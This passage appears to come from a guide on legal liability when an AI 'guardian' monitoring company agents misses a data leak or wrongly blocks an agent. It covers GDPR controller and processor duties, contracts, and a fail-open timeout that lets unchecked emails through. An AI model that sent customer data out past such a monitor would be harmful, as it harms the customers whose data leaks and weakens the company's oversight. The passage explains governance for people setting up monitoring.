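If the guardian misses an email that sends customers' names to a stranger, the company has to answer for it first. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for protecting it, and it can't pass that responsibility to software. Customers harmed because the company broke the law can claim compensation under Article 82.

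The supplier of an outside guardian will usually count as a processor, a business that handles personal data on the company's behalf. The supplier is liable to the company's customers if it breaks the GDPR's duties for processors or goes against the company's lawful instructions. If the guardian misses a violation, that doesn't prove the supplier did either. The company might recover some of its losses from the supplier, depending on their contract.

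When a guardian wrongly blocks an agent, the consequences are mainly contractual. If Jana doesn't get the figures and the audit is late, the company may have to pay for the delay. Whether it can reclaim the money depends on what the guardian's supplier promised. Some blocks can also cause the company to break the law. If a customer asks for a copy of her data and the guardian blocks the reply, the company still has to answer her by the legal deadline.

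The company's registry should name the person responsible for each agent and for the guardian. Someone also has to be responsible for deciding what happens when the guardian fails. If the company chose to let emails go out unchecked when the guardian takes more than a second to reply, and names leak as a result, it may have to explain that choice.
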